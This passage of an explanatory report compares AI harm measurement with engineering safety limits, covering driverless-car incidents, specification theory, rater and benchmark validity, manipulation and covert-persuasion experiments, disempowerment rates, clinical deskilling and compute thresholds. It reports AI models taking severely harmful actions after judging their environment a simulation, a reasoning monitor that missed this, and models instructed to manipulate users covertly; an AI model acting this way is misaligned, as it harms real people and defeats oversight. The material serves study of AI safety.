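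All four incidents happened partly because the machines could reach the internet, which is a physical cause rather than a semantic one. Anthropic thinks none would have occurred if the exercises had been isolated as intended, and isolating them does not require anyone to decide which companies are real.

### Closed freeways

Driverless cars are a mixed case, because most of the harm they can do is physical. When two cars collide, the distance between them has fallen to zero. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, describes the change in a vehicle's velocity during a crash as one of the best predictors of injury. A car can measure distance and speed many times a second and act on them.

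Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. It estimates that human drivers on similar streets would have had 3.77, so its cars had 82 percent fewer. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by IIHS, an institute that US insurers fund, found 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police.

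On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed section of Route 101, a freeway near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California then barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions. The 82 percent figure doesn't contradict the state's judgment, because it counts crashes that have already happened, and the human benchmark behind it leaves out freeways.

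A closed lane can look safe by the measures that prevent collisions. It may be empty for hundreds of meters, and a car driving midway between two rows of cones keeps its distance from both. But the cones mean that there may be workers, a trench or a missing road surface farther on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), from the US road safety regulator, attributes earlier incidents to the cars "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failing to recognize the construction zone, or both. In one group of these incidents, seven cars drove between lane-closure cones near San Francisco on a single day in May, according to The Washington Times (2026). Waymo stopped its freeway rides, issued a recall and resumed service later in the year, before the November incidents.

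Later in November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The cars had entered closed lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. A raised palm that is an order from a police officer may be a greeting from a pedestrian.

Road authorities could make some of this meaning measurable by publishing the coordinates of every closure. A car could then treat a closed lane as a wall, and an ordinary distance limit would keep it out. This would work for planned roadworks, but not when an officer decides on the spot to stop traffic.

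### Whether a specification must leave something out

*On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) argues that no specification can completely capture a concept like harm, which would mean the problem is more than missing data. The paper is a short summary of work in progress and states its main results without full proofs.

Young treats harm as a random variable O, which for simplicity can be "harmful" or "harmless" in each case. Its entropy, H(O), measures in bits how uncertain the answer is before anyone examines the case. If 100 of every 1,000 answers a chatbot might give are harmful, H(O) is about 0.47 bits. Let S be the verdict that the specification gives in each case. The mutual information I(O;S) is the amount by which knowing the verdict reduces the uncertainty about harm. Young's theorem is that whenever H(O) is greater than zero and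 the concept is external to the system,

I(O;S) < H(O),

so some uncertainty about harm always remains, however much data the system learned from.

Young derives this from the data processing inequality, a standard result that processing data can't add information to it. If the people or programs that wrote the specification learned about harm only from a set of examples, the specification can't contain more information about harm than the examples did. But this result only gives "less than or equal to". If a camera perfectly records the toss of a fair coin, for example, the coin is external to the camera and has an entropy of 1 bit, and the recording carries exactly 1 bit about it. For the inequality to be strict, something about harm has to be missing from everything the specification draws on. Young gets this from the "externality" of harm, which assumes most of what the theorem is meant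 to show. The assumption is plausible, but its support comes from the example of the woman with the cold remedy, not from the mathematics.

The inequality also does not give the size of the gap. It holds whether a specification misjudges half of all cases or one in a billion.

Nor is a gap peculiar to harm. A pressure gauge is incomplete too, and engineers allow for that by setting the limit lower. The same can be done crudely with advice. Take two rules for the chatbot with 100 harmful answers in every 1,000:

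| Rule | Harmful answers blocked (of 100) | Harmless answers blocked (of 900) | I(O;S) / H(O) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 90 | 90 | 0.45 |
| Cautious | 100 | 500 | 0.17 |

Young proposes the ratio in the last column as a measure of how well a system is aligned. The cautious rule prevents every harmful answer but has the lower ratio, because knowing that it blocked an answer still leaves much doubt about whether the answer was harmful. A specification can therefore be very incomplete in Young's sense and still be safe, although this one also blocks 500 useful answers.

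Advice is harder to limit safely than pressure because it can need a much larger margin. If a gauge might read 10 psi low, the plant can allow for the error by setting its pressure limit 10 psi lower. If the chatbot halved the dose it recommends to everyone, the woman with the cold remedy would still take 6 grams of paracetamol a day, well over the maximum. To protect her without knowing about the remedy, it would have to recommend none to anyone. A hidden fact can therefore require a margin as large as the whole operating range, which rarely happens with a working gauge.

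### Ambiguous terms and 3-SAT

Young's other theoretical result concerns the work required to check that an AI system has interpreted its principles correctly, which Young argues the system should do before following them. In a simplified version of this problem, each ambiguous term in a specification has two possible meanings, and constraints limit how the meanings may combine. For instance, "patient" might or might not include a patient's unborn child, and one constraint might rule out including the child when "harm" has its broader meaning. The task is to find out whether any choice of meanings satisfies all the constraints.

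Young shows that this task is at least as hard as 3-SAT, a well-known logic problem, by turning each 3-SAT variable into an ambiguous term and each logical clause into a constraint. The task is therefore NP-complete, which means that a computer can quickly check a proposed set of meanings, but no known method quickly finds one that works in every case. With 100 ambiguous terms there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰, which is too many to try. Young concludes that exhaustive checking faces a "provably intractable barrier" and that any system that judges quickly must use shortcuts.

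This claim is stronger than the result supports. NP-complete problems are intractable only if P differs from NP, which nobody has proved. NP-completeness also concerns the worst cases as problems grow. Chip designers routinely use software to solve such logic problems with many thousands of variables, because practical problems have structure that the software can exploit. Whether specifications written by people resemble the easy cases or the hard ones is an empirical question.

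The theory has also changed since Young wrote. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the worst-case time to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. In October 2026 OpenAI released a machine-checked refutation, which Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, and Anthropic posted its own. The worst-case time now has an upper bound that grows more slowly than 2 to the power of any fixed fraction of n.

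The refutation removes one reason to think that Young's problem must be hopeless at moderate sizes, but it doesn't show that the problem is easy at large ones. A method that took 2^(n/log₂ n) steps, which grows more slowly than any exponential, would need only about 34,000 steps for 100 ambiguous terms but more than 10³⁰ for 1,000.

The difficulty of the paracetamol question has little to do with search. Even if a computer could instantly settle every ambiguous term, it would still have no information about what is in the woman's medicine cabinet. A consistent set of meanings might also be wrong. For example, Mythos 5's mistaken account of its situation was fairly consistent, since it interpreted even the outside companies that examined its software as part of the exercise.

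### Limits on speed, force and reach

Young proposes limiting what the uncertainty can lead to instead of trying to remove it. Hardware would restrict an AI system's speed, force and operational reach whatever its software did. These limits would apply regardless of anyone's arguments or intentions, just as a circuit breaker trips at a certain current. Young also asks whether physical limits might make the checking problem easier by reducing the number of situations a specification has to cover.

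Limits on speed, force and reach are sensible for robots, and factories already limit the speed and force of robots that work beside people. These limits cover injuries from impact and crushing, which are the harms that already have measurable variables. But a nursing robot can hand a patient the wrong pill while staying within every limit on speed and force. Reach is the most useful of the three because it also applies to software such as chatbots, which have no speed or force to limit. A program can be restricted in which computers it contacts. However, the paracetamol answer does its damage through the person who reads it, and a chatbot that can't reach anybody is useless.

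### People as the measuring instrument

If a harm can't be measured directly, developers can ask people to judge outputs and then limit the share they judge harmful. How much these raters agree with one another is a rough guide to their accuracy.

For *BeaverTails* (2023), a large collection of chatbot answers, Jiaming Ji and colleagues had crowdworkers mark each answer as safe or unsafe. The workers agreed about 82 percent of the time. Two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time, since the workers marked slightly more than half the answers unsafe. When the workers had to choose the less harmful of two answers, they agreed only about 61 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. People can sort fairly clear cases but find it much harder to judge how harmful something is. An operating limit requires that judgment of degree, because it needs a quantity that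 can be nearer to or farther from its threshold.

Some of the disagreement between raters is not random, so averaging over more raters would not cancel it out as it would the noise in a pressure sensor's readings. Charvi Rastogi and colleagues (2024) had 630 people, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, rate about 1,000 AI-generated images. Demographic groups differed significantly in how severe they thought the harm was, and by different amounts for different kinds of harm. The participants' ratings also differed from those of experts a developer had trained on its safety policies.

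Suppose 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of another consider an answer harmful. A panel drawn equally from the two will rate it harmful 50 percent of the time, and a panel drawn nine-tenths from the first group will do so 74 percent of the time. Hiring a thousand more raters in the same proportions makes each figure more precise but doesn't close the gap between them. If the limit is 60 percent, whether the answer passes depends on whom the developer hired. It may be legitimate for the developer to decide whose judgment counts, but reading a thermometer doesn't require that decision.

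### Whether safety tests measure safety

Developers mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring method, because rating every output by hand is too slow. A benchmark has construct validity if it measures what it is named after. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many used vague or contested definitions of what they claimed to measure, and only 16 percent used statistical tests to compare models. The review covered benchmarks of all kinds, so it doesn't give a failure rate for safety tests, but it suggests that a score labeled "harmlessness" should be checked for what it measures and how reliably.

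In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues compared models' scores on safety benchmarks with the models' general ability and found that the two rise together on many of the benchmarks. A developer could therefore report progress on safety after only training a more capable model. More capable models may be safer in some of these respects, but such a score can't show whether the developer's safety work achieved anything.

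Anthropic faced this problem after its incidents. Its pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehavior this serious, partly because none had combined mixed signs of reality and simulation with an exercise that had no permitted solution. Anthropic then built a test that did. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30 percent. But the newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in the test. The 30 percent could therefore reflect a willingness to harm real companies or an ability to recognize a test, and the score alone doesn't show which, though the two have opposite implications for safety.

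### Learned definitions inside a formal rule

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest two ways to deal with the difficulty of specifying harm, neither of which requires a full definition. One is to put a learned component inside a formal rule. The rule might be "never send an answer whose estimated probability of harm exceeds 1 in 10,000", with a neural network, trained on examples, supplying the estimate. People can still prove things about the rule's logic, and the network handles the part that nobody can write down. This is level 4 on their scale of specifications, which runs from 0 (none at all) to 7 (everything people might want, in every context).

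A proof about such a rule is only as reliable as the network, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that Goodhart's law applies to stand-ins for harm. The network also needs the relevant facts. Training can't enable it to detect the cold remedy in a question that doesn't mention it, though the network could learn to have the chatbot ask.

The evidence from Anthropic's monitors is mixed but fairly encouraging. In tests on the incidents, the company's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behavior. A separate monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated and conclude that no real harm was occurring. Because the tests used known incidents, they are weaker evidence of how the monitors would perform on new ones. They do suggest that a learned monitor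 should get its facts from a source other than the system it monitors.

The other reply is to specify safety for a whole system instead of each part. Engineers can define a collision and require that a car avoid one, even though they can't prove that its vision software is correct, because nobody can formally define what makes a pattern of pixels a pedestrian. For driverless cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a "rulebook" that ranks the rules by priority, along with monitors that switch the car to a simpler backup if it leaves the conditions its designers assumed.

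This can also help with advice when the harm has to pass through a point where someone can measure it. A pharmacy's computer can add up the paracetamol in everything a customer buys there without interpreting what a chatbot told her. This approach doesn't help with advice to quit a job or end a marriage, because there is no similar point at which to measure the harm.

The freeway closures test both replies because the defect described in NHTSA's report has two parts. The first is that the car gives avoiding other hazards priority over respecting a closure. Engineers can read the order of the rules, correct it and prove that the car follows it. The second is that a learned component fails to recognize a construction zone. If a proof takes that component's output as given, a car could satisfy it and still drive between the cones.

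## Social and delayed harms

Even a perfect monitor of individual answers could miss a harm that builds up over months of conversations or appears only when millions of people use the same system. Researchers have begun to measure several such harms, including manipulation, emotional dependence and the loss of professional skill. A measurement can support a limit if it changes before the damage occurs and some value marks a failure, or at least an unacceptable risk.

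### Counting manipulative tactics

In nine experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the US and India, Google DeepMind tested whether its Gemini 3 Pro model could manipulate people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for instance by exaggerating a danger to frighten them. It distinguishes this from rational persuasion, which gives people facts and arguments they can examine.

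The experiments covered public policy, investments and health supplements. Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read cards that argued for one side. The rest had a conversation of at least five exchanges with the model, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. In half of these conversations the model also had instructions to use specific manipulative tactics, and in the other half it had instructions not to deceive anyone. Participants then gave their view again and decided whether to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus for a trial of a supplement.

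Akbulut and colleagues measured efficacy and propensity. Efficacy is how much more often people changed their beliefs or acted after talking to the model than after reading the cards. Propensity is the share of the model's responses that contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. Another AI model counted these responses, but only for public policy, the one topic on which the researchers had checked its judgments.

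Tactics appear in a conversation before the person makes up their mind, so a count of them could be a useful precursor variable if it predicted the result. In the policy experiments it mostly didn't. The model used a tactic in 30.3 percent of its responses when told to manipulate and in 8.8 percent when told only which side to argue. But it won over almost the same share of the people who had started on the other side:

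| Topic | After reading cards | Model told which side to argue | Model also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The gap between 46 and 49 percent could easily be due to chance. The instruction to manipulate made a clear difference only in health, but nobody counted the tactics in those conversations. Results for individual tactics were also mixed. People were less likely to change their minds when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on people's sources of information. These are only correlations. A model might, for example, appeal to guilt when the person is already unconvinced.

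A limit on tactics would therefore do little to limit how many people change their minds about a policy, but it might still be worth having. The efficacy figures include people who sensibly changed their view after hearing a good argument, which is not a harm. Akbulut and colleagues also consider manipulation wrong in itself, whether or not it works, because it undermines a person's reasoning. On that view the tactics are the harm, and counting them measures it directly, although not very accurately. The AI judge was right about 95 percent of the time on clear examples, but it agreed with human raters on only 57 percent of deliberately difficult ones.

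The line at 50 on the belief scale isn't a failure threshold either. Someone who moves from 49 to 51 counts as persuaded, but someone who moves from 0 to 49 does not, even though nothing in particular happens to a person at 50. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) reports that DeepMind has nevertheless added an exploratory threshold for manipulation to its safety framework.

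A separate experiment supports the finding about tactics. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people asked a chatbot for everyday advice. Some of the chatbots had a hidden aim, such as making the person more dependent on AI. The researchers scored every conversation with existing tools for detecting manipulation and persuasion. Of nine scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated to a statistically significant degree with how far people's beliefs moved, and that correlation was just 0.14, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

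Shen and colleagues also had four AI models read the conversations and predict each person's final belief. The best model was off by about 14 points on average. Beliefs moved by about 16 points on average, so predicting no change for everyone would have been nearly as accurate.

### Whether small doses of persuasion add up

The amount of information in a conversation predicts persuasion much better than manipulative tactics do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader, including elite debaters and professional canvassers. The AI systems shifted people's agreement with a policy by about 14 points out of 100, compared with about 8 for the debaters. They also raised more than three times as much money for a charity as the canvassers. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders,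 the average number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how far people's views moved.

A computer can count claims during a conversation. When the AI had to write at human speed and length, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its persuasive effect fell by about 4 points, to roughly 10. A limit on claims would also make the AI worse at informing people. Inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones, and people were largely unable to tell them apart, so the count doesn't show whether the AI is informing people or misleading them.

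In these conversations, the AI was trying to persuade someone who had agreed to discuss the subject. Many people worry more about a chatbot that slips small amounts of persuasion into ordinary use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this with 3,160 people who had already used the researchers' chatbot for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Two other groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of these groups finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against each person's view.

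The eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, an estimate too uncertain to rule out zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive measure combining three questions, the covert effect was just detectable, at about a tenth the size of the open one.

Most people in the covert group received very few doses, so the result is weak evidence that small doses don't add up. Four in ten never had a conversation in which basic income came up, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. The group averaged two or three such conversations per person in eight weeks. The passages about basic income were also short, at about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group.

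The figures count against the simplest model of accumulation, in which persuasion is proportional to the number of words and never wears off. Two covert conversations contain about half as many words on the subject as the open one, so under this model the covert group should have moved about half as far, or more. It moved about a tenth as far, and even the top of the researchers' uncertainty range is only about a fifth.

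Fading probably explains part of the difference, because Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. To see what fading does to repeated doses, suppose each weekly dose moves opinion by d points and a share k of the accumulated effect survives until the next week. After n weeks the total is

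d(1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹),

which for doses of 1 point gives:

| Share surviving each week | Total after 8 weeks | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 points | No limit |
| 96% | 7 points | 25 points |
| 50% | 2 points | 2 points |

Miner's rule for metal fatigue and the daily noise dose resemble the first row because nothing in either sum fades. The second row roughly matches the decline that Hackenburg and colleagues found, if the effect on opinions faded at a steady rate over ten months. Such effects may instead fade quickly at first. In the covert group's experiment, the effect was about three times the average among people who had an opportunity to discuss basic income on the last day, but much smaller among those who had one at any time in the last week. This comparison is only suggestive, because people's own behavior determined who had an opportunity.

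So persuasion could accumulate substantially if persuasive conversations were frequent and their effects faded slowly, but nobody has tested this yet. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings for persuasion received 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest openings, and were no more persuaded. But this compares 1.9 conversations with 0.8, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a hundred. A company that tried a hundred might also lose users. Even with so few persuasive conversations, people in the covert group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

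A small effect on each person can still matter in an election, because elections have a sharp threshold. If 49.6 percent of voters support a proposal, a shift of 1 point passes it. But a typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, so it can't reliably detect a shift that small. Crossing 50 percent also doesn't show that anything has gone wrong, because honest campaigns try to cross it too.

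### One conversation in a thousand

Studies of distress and dependence start from real conversations instead of experiments. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to rate 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week in December 2025. They wanted to know how often a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, replace their values, or lead them to act against those values. They call this disempowerment.

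Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so a study of Claude conversations mainly rated their potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. For beliefs, the ratings ran from "none", where Claude corrected misunderstandings, to "severe", where it confirmed a delusion or made something up. About 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, compared with 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions, such as sending a partner a message that Claude had written. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships had a moderate or severe rating of some kind, compared with under 1 percent of those about software.

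The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already happened, such as a user writing that a message "wasn't me". In 0.048 percent of conversations they found evidence that someone had acted on a distorted belief, and in 0.018 percent they found evidence of a regretted or inauthentic action. These are probably underestimates, because a person who regrets taking advice may never go back to tell the chatbot.

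OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives rates for users as well as messages:

| Possible signs of | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million, so 0.07 percent is at least 560,000 people. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT caused their symptoms. Some people in any large population have psychosis or mania, and OpenAI did not compare its users with similar people who don't use chatbots.

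A person's mental health depends on their own conversations and circumstances, not on the average across 800 million users. Tank pressure is also an average, but it directly causes the tank to burst. A rate of 1 in 1,000 could come from a thousand people who each had one bad conversation or from ten who each had a hundred. Sharma and colleagues couldn't distinguish these cases because they examined conversations separately to protect privacy.

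A rate can also change without any change in people's situations. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 conversations about relationships, 8 percent of them worrying, and 900,000 about software, 0.5 percent of them worrying. The overall rate is 1.25 percent. If the number of software conversations doubles and their rate stays the same, the overall rate drops to about 0.9 percent, even though the relationship conversations haven't changed and the total number of worrying conversations has risen.

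Rare events are also hard to count. Suppose 100 messages in a million show signs of psychosis, and a detector finds 99 of them but wrongly flags 1 in every 1,000 of the others. It will flag about 1,100 messages, roughly 1,000 of them by mistake. If engineers then halve the rate of false flags, the measured rate will fall by almost half without any change in people's health. OpenAI warns that small differences in method can greatly change its figures, and the clinicians who judged its model's responses agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

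Such rates are still useful in the way accident counts are. OpenAI used its categories to retrain its model, and estimates that responses falling short of its standards became 65 to 80 percent less common. This estimate covers what the model writes and does not measure the effect on users' health.

A rating of one person's conversation is closer to a state variable than any of these rates, because it describes someone whom a developer could still help. Sharma and colleagues found that worrying conversations usually escalated, with each confirmation from Claude leading to a more elaborate belief. A monitor could respond when a conversation's rating moves from mild to moderate. Anthropic says its safeguards mostly check single exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. Checking a person's whole history would help, but it would somewhat reduce their privacy.

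User ratings would be a poor warning signal. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Their approval fell below average once there were signs that they had acted against their own values, which was too late to prevent the action. Approval stayed high when users had acted on false beliefs.

### Skills that fade while the software is on

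When AI does part of a job, the people who used to do it may get worse at it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can now highlight possible growths on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without such software at four Polish centers that had introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures in the three months before the software was introduced, and in 22.4 percent of 648 procedures in the three months after.

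*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that doctors lose skill this way. It cautions that the Polish study was a simple before-and-after comparison, so differences in patients or season might explain some of the drop. The drop could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

Some evidence on beginners points the other way. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors, a very small sample, and found that those who had trained with the software did better in their later colonoscopies. The two results are compatible, because software might teach a novice what to look for and also let an expert look less carefully. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which describes a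 more recent trial, says that evidence on the long-term effects is still scarce.

The detection rate is a good precursor variable because it drops years before a missed adenoma becomes cancer and has a known relationship to the harm. An abstract in *Sixth Annual Mediclinic Middle East Research Conference* cites an estimate that each additional percentage point of detection lowers a patient's risk of colon cancer by 3 percent. If that holds in reverse, a fall of 6 points would raise the risk by about 20 percent. The same abstract gives 25 percent as the recognized minimum detection rate for first-time screening, but this is an agreed standard, and the risk at 24 percent is only slightly higher than at 26.

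Loss of skill is difficult to observe because a hospital that always uses the software could have excellent results while its doctors' own ability declines. It would find out only when the software failed. To measure unassisted skill, the hospital has to switch the software off for some patients.

Measurement also takes time. The Polish doctors averaged 34 unassisted procedures each in the second period. Over 34 procedures, a doctor whose true rate is 25 percent could easily have an observed rate between 10 and 40 percent, so a 6-point drop in one doctor's rate would be undetectable. Measuring one doctor's rate to within 3 points would take about 800 procedures.

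### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, addresses the slowest and largest of these possible harms. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions will need people less, and people will lose some of their power to make institutions serve them. This can happen without any AI system rebelling. Each step, such as replacing an employee with cheaper software, can make sense to whoever takes it. The losses can also reinforce one another, as when companies that rely on AI use their profits to lobby for laws that favor it.

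*Who's in Charge?*, by Sharma and colleagues, two of whom helped develop this argument, connects it to individual conversations. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams work faster but their output reflects their human members' values less well, the economy could reward a loss of judgment long before AI replaces anybody.

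Kulveit and colleagues suggest watching indicators such as workers' share of national income, the share of popular culture that AI produces, and AI's role in corporate and government decisions. All of these would probably change before people lost control, but each is a loose proxy. Workers' share of income could fall to almost nothing while people prospered, if everyone owned shares in AI companies. It could also stay high while people lost influence, for example if judges kept their salaries but signed whatever an AI system drafted. And it can fall without modern AI, as it did in the United States by several percentage points in the decade after 2000.

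Critics of the argument point out that people can have power without being economically useful. Retired people do little paid work, yet they vote, own property and receive pensions. Capable AI that faithfully served its users could also help them notice that they were losing influence and organize to keep it. These are good reasons to doubt that the outcome is inevitable. But retired people are secure partly because their societies still depend on human workers and voters, so their example doesn't show what would happen if that dependence ended. And an AI system that serves its user faithfully may still help that user take influence from others.

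Nobody knows what value of any indicator would be too low. With only one world economy to observe, everyone is in the same position as the town that depends on a single lake. The time available to act is uncertain partly because people may become less able to correct the problem as it grows, whereas a chemical reactor's cooling system is as strong at 130°C as at 100°C. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about this, the last chance to reverse the problem could come well before the loss was obvious.

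### Limits without a sharp threshold

NIOSH could recommend a noise limit even though hearing loss has no sharp threshold, because it had a dose for each worker, a hearing test and an unexposed group for comparison. Radiation limits rest on similar evidence. Regulators generally assume that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose, with no safe level, and estimate the risk of small doses from what happened to people who received large ones.

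For AI, that kind of estimate can be badly wrong. Scaling the effect of the open conversation by word count would have overestimated the effect of covert persuasion about fivefold. Persuasion researchers do have comparison groups, though, and could measure the effects of more frequent exposure.

A dose limit for distress or dependence would be harder to justify on present evidence. Suppose people who talk to a chatbot for three hours a day show signs of distress twice as often as people who use it for ten minutes. The conversations may be harming them, or distressed people may have more reason to talk. NIOSH had less of this problem with noise, since people don't take noisy jobs because they are losing their hearing. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different amounts of use and follow them for months, and they can't run such an experiment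 on a whole society.

A limit on chatbot use also differs from a limit on noise because it may cut off a conversation the person needs. Noise does nothing for workers, so a lower dose is always better for them. Radiation rules recognize this distinction. They limit the doses of hospital staff but set no fixed limit for patients, because the exposure is part of a patient's care and a doctor has to judge whether each one is worthwhile.

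Colonoscopy comes closest to meeting the requirements for a dose limit. The dose could be the share of procedures that a doctor performs with the software, and the detection rate gives early warning of a harm whose size researchers can estimate. In three months, the four Polish centers together performed enough unassisted procedures to measure their doctors' combined rate to within about 3 points, so they could detect a 6-point fall in the group but not in a single doctor. The curve relating dose to loss of skill is still missing. The Polish study compares doctors before and after the software arrived, which doesn't show how much unassisted practice they would need to keep their skill.

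## Compute, capability and damage thresholds in AI rules

Laws and company policies for the most capable AI models already contain thresholds, though few are set on a variable as closely tied to harm as a doctor's detection rate. Lawmakers have set numerical thresholds for the amount of computation used to train a model and for the deaths it might help cause. Developers describe levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Such thresholds exist for weapons and cyberattacks, but there are almost none for emotional dependence or loss of skill.

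### Fifty casualties in a single incident

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Part of its definition of such a risk is that a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with this and similar laws, uses nearly the same figures but counts deaths but not injuries. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on dangerous capabilities, sets much higher thresholds. It treats a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

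Deaths and losses are counted after the harm has happened, so they can't trigger an interlock. The law uses them to describe the future incidents a developer has to plan for, much as aircraft designers choose a limit load. Designers can calculate how a gust loads a wing, but an AI developer has to judge how likely a model is to contribute to a kind of attack that may never have happened. The figure of 50 casualties doesn't correspond to anything the developer can measure beforehand.

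The thresholds apply to a "single incident", so harm spread over many incidents can stay below them however large the total. If a chatbot's bad medical advice killed 300 people in a year, each in a different household, no incident would kill more than one person, and the harm would not come near the threshold for deaths. A poisoning that killed 51 people at one dinner would cross it. Cancers missed by deskilled doctors would also be spread over many hospitals and years. The law also covers only a few routes to harm, including expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developer's control. Bad medical advice would fall outside it even if all the deaths occurred in one incident.

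### Counting calculations

Lawmakers mostly use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which models their rules cover. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵.

For a language model, engineers estimate the number as

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

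where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens needs about 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, just under California's line. On 20,000 chips that each manage 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the training would take about 139 days and would pass the EU's line after two weeks.

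Compute therefore meets two of the four conditions very well. Developers can calculate it before training starts, and it gives months of warning. The EU requires them to notify regulators within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed its compute threshold.

Training compute leaves out some of what makes a model capable. Caputo (2025) points out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that most of these laws assume developers make models more capable mainly by enlarging pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Companies have since found other methods, such as letting a model reason at length before it answers. California's total includes later training as well as pretraining, but neither total includes the computation a finished model does for its users.

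Developers also get more from each operation than they used to. In *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, often far fewer. These included models that advanced the frontier. California's definition could therefore miss some of the most capable models in the world. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, a developer can do with 10²⁵ operations what took 10²⁶ a little over three years earlier, so models below a fixed legal threshold will keep getting more capable.

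Neither 10²⁵ nor 10²⁶ operations is a failure threshold. No test has shown that models become dangerous at either figure, and one jurisdiction's figure is ten times the other's. The EU's law partly allows for this by letting a developer argue that a model above its threshold poses no systemic risk, and by letting the European Commission designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

### Five criteria and what they leave out

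Developers' own policies try to get closer to the hazard by asking what a model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks a capability most closely, and prepares safeguards for it, if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

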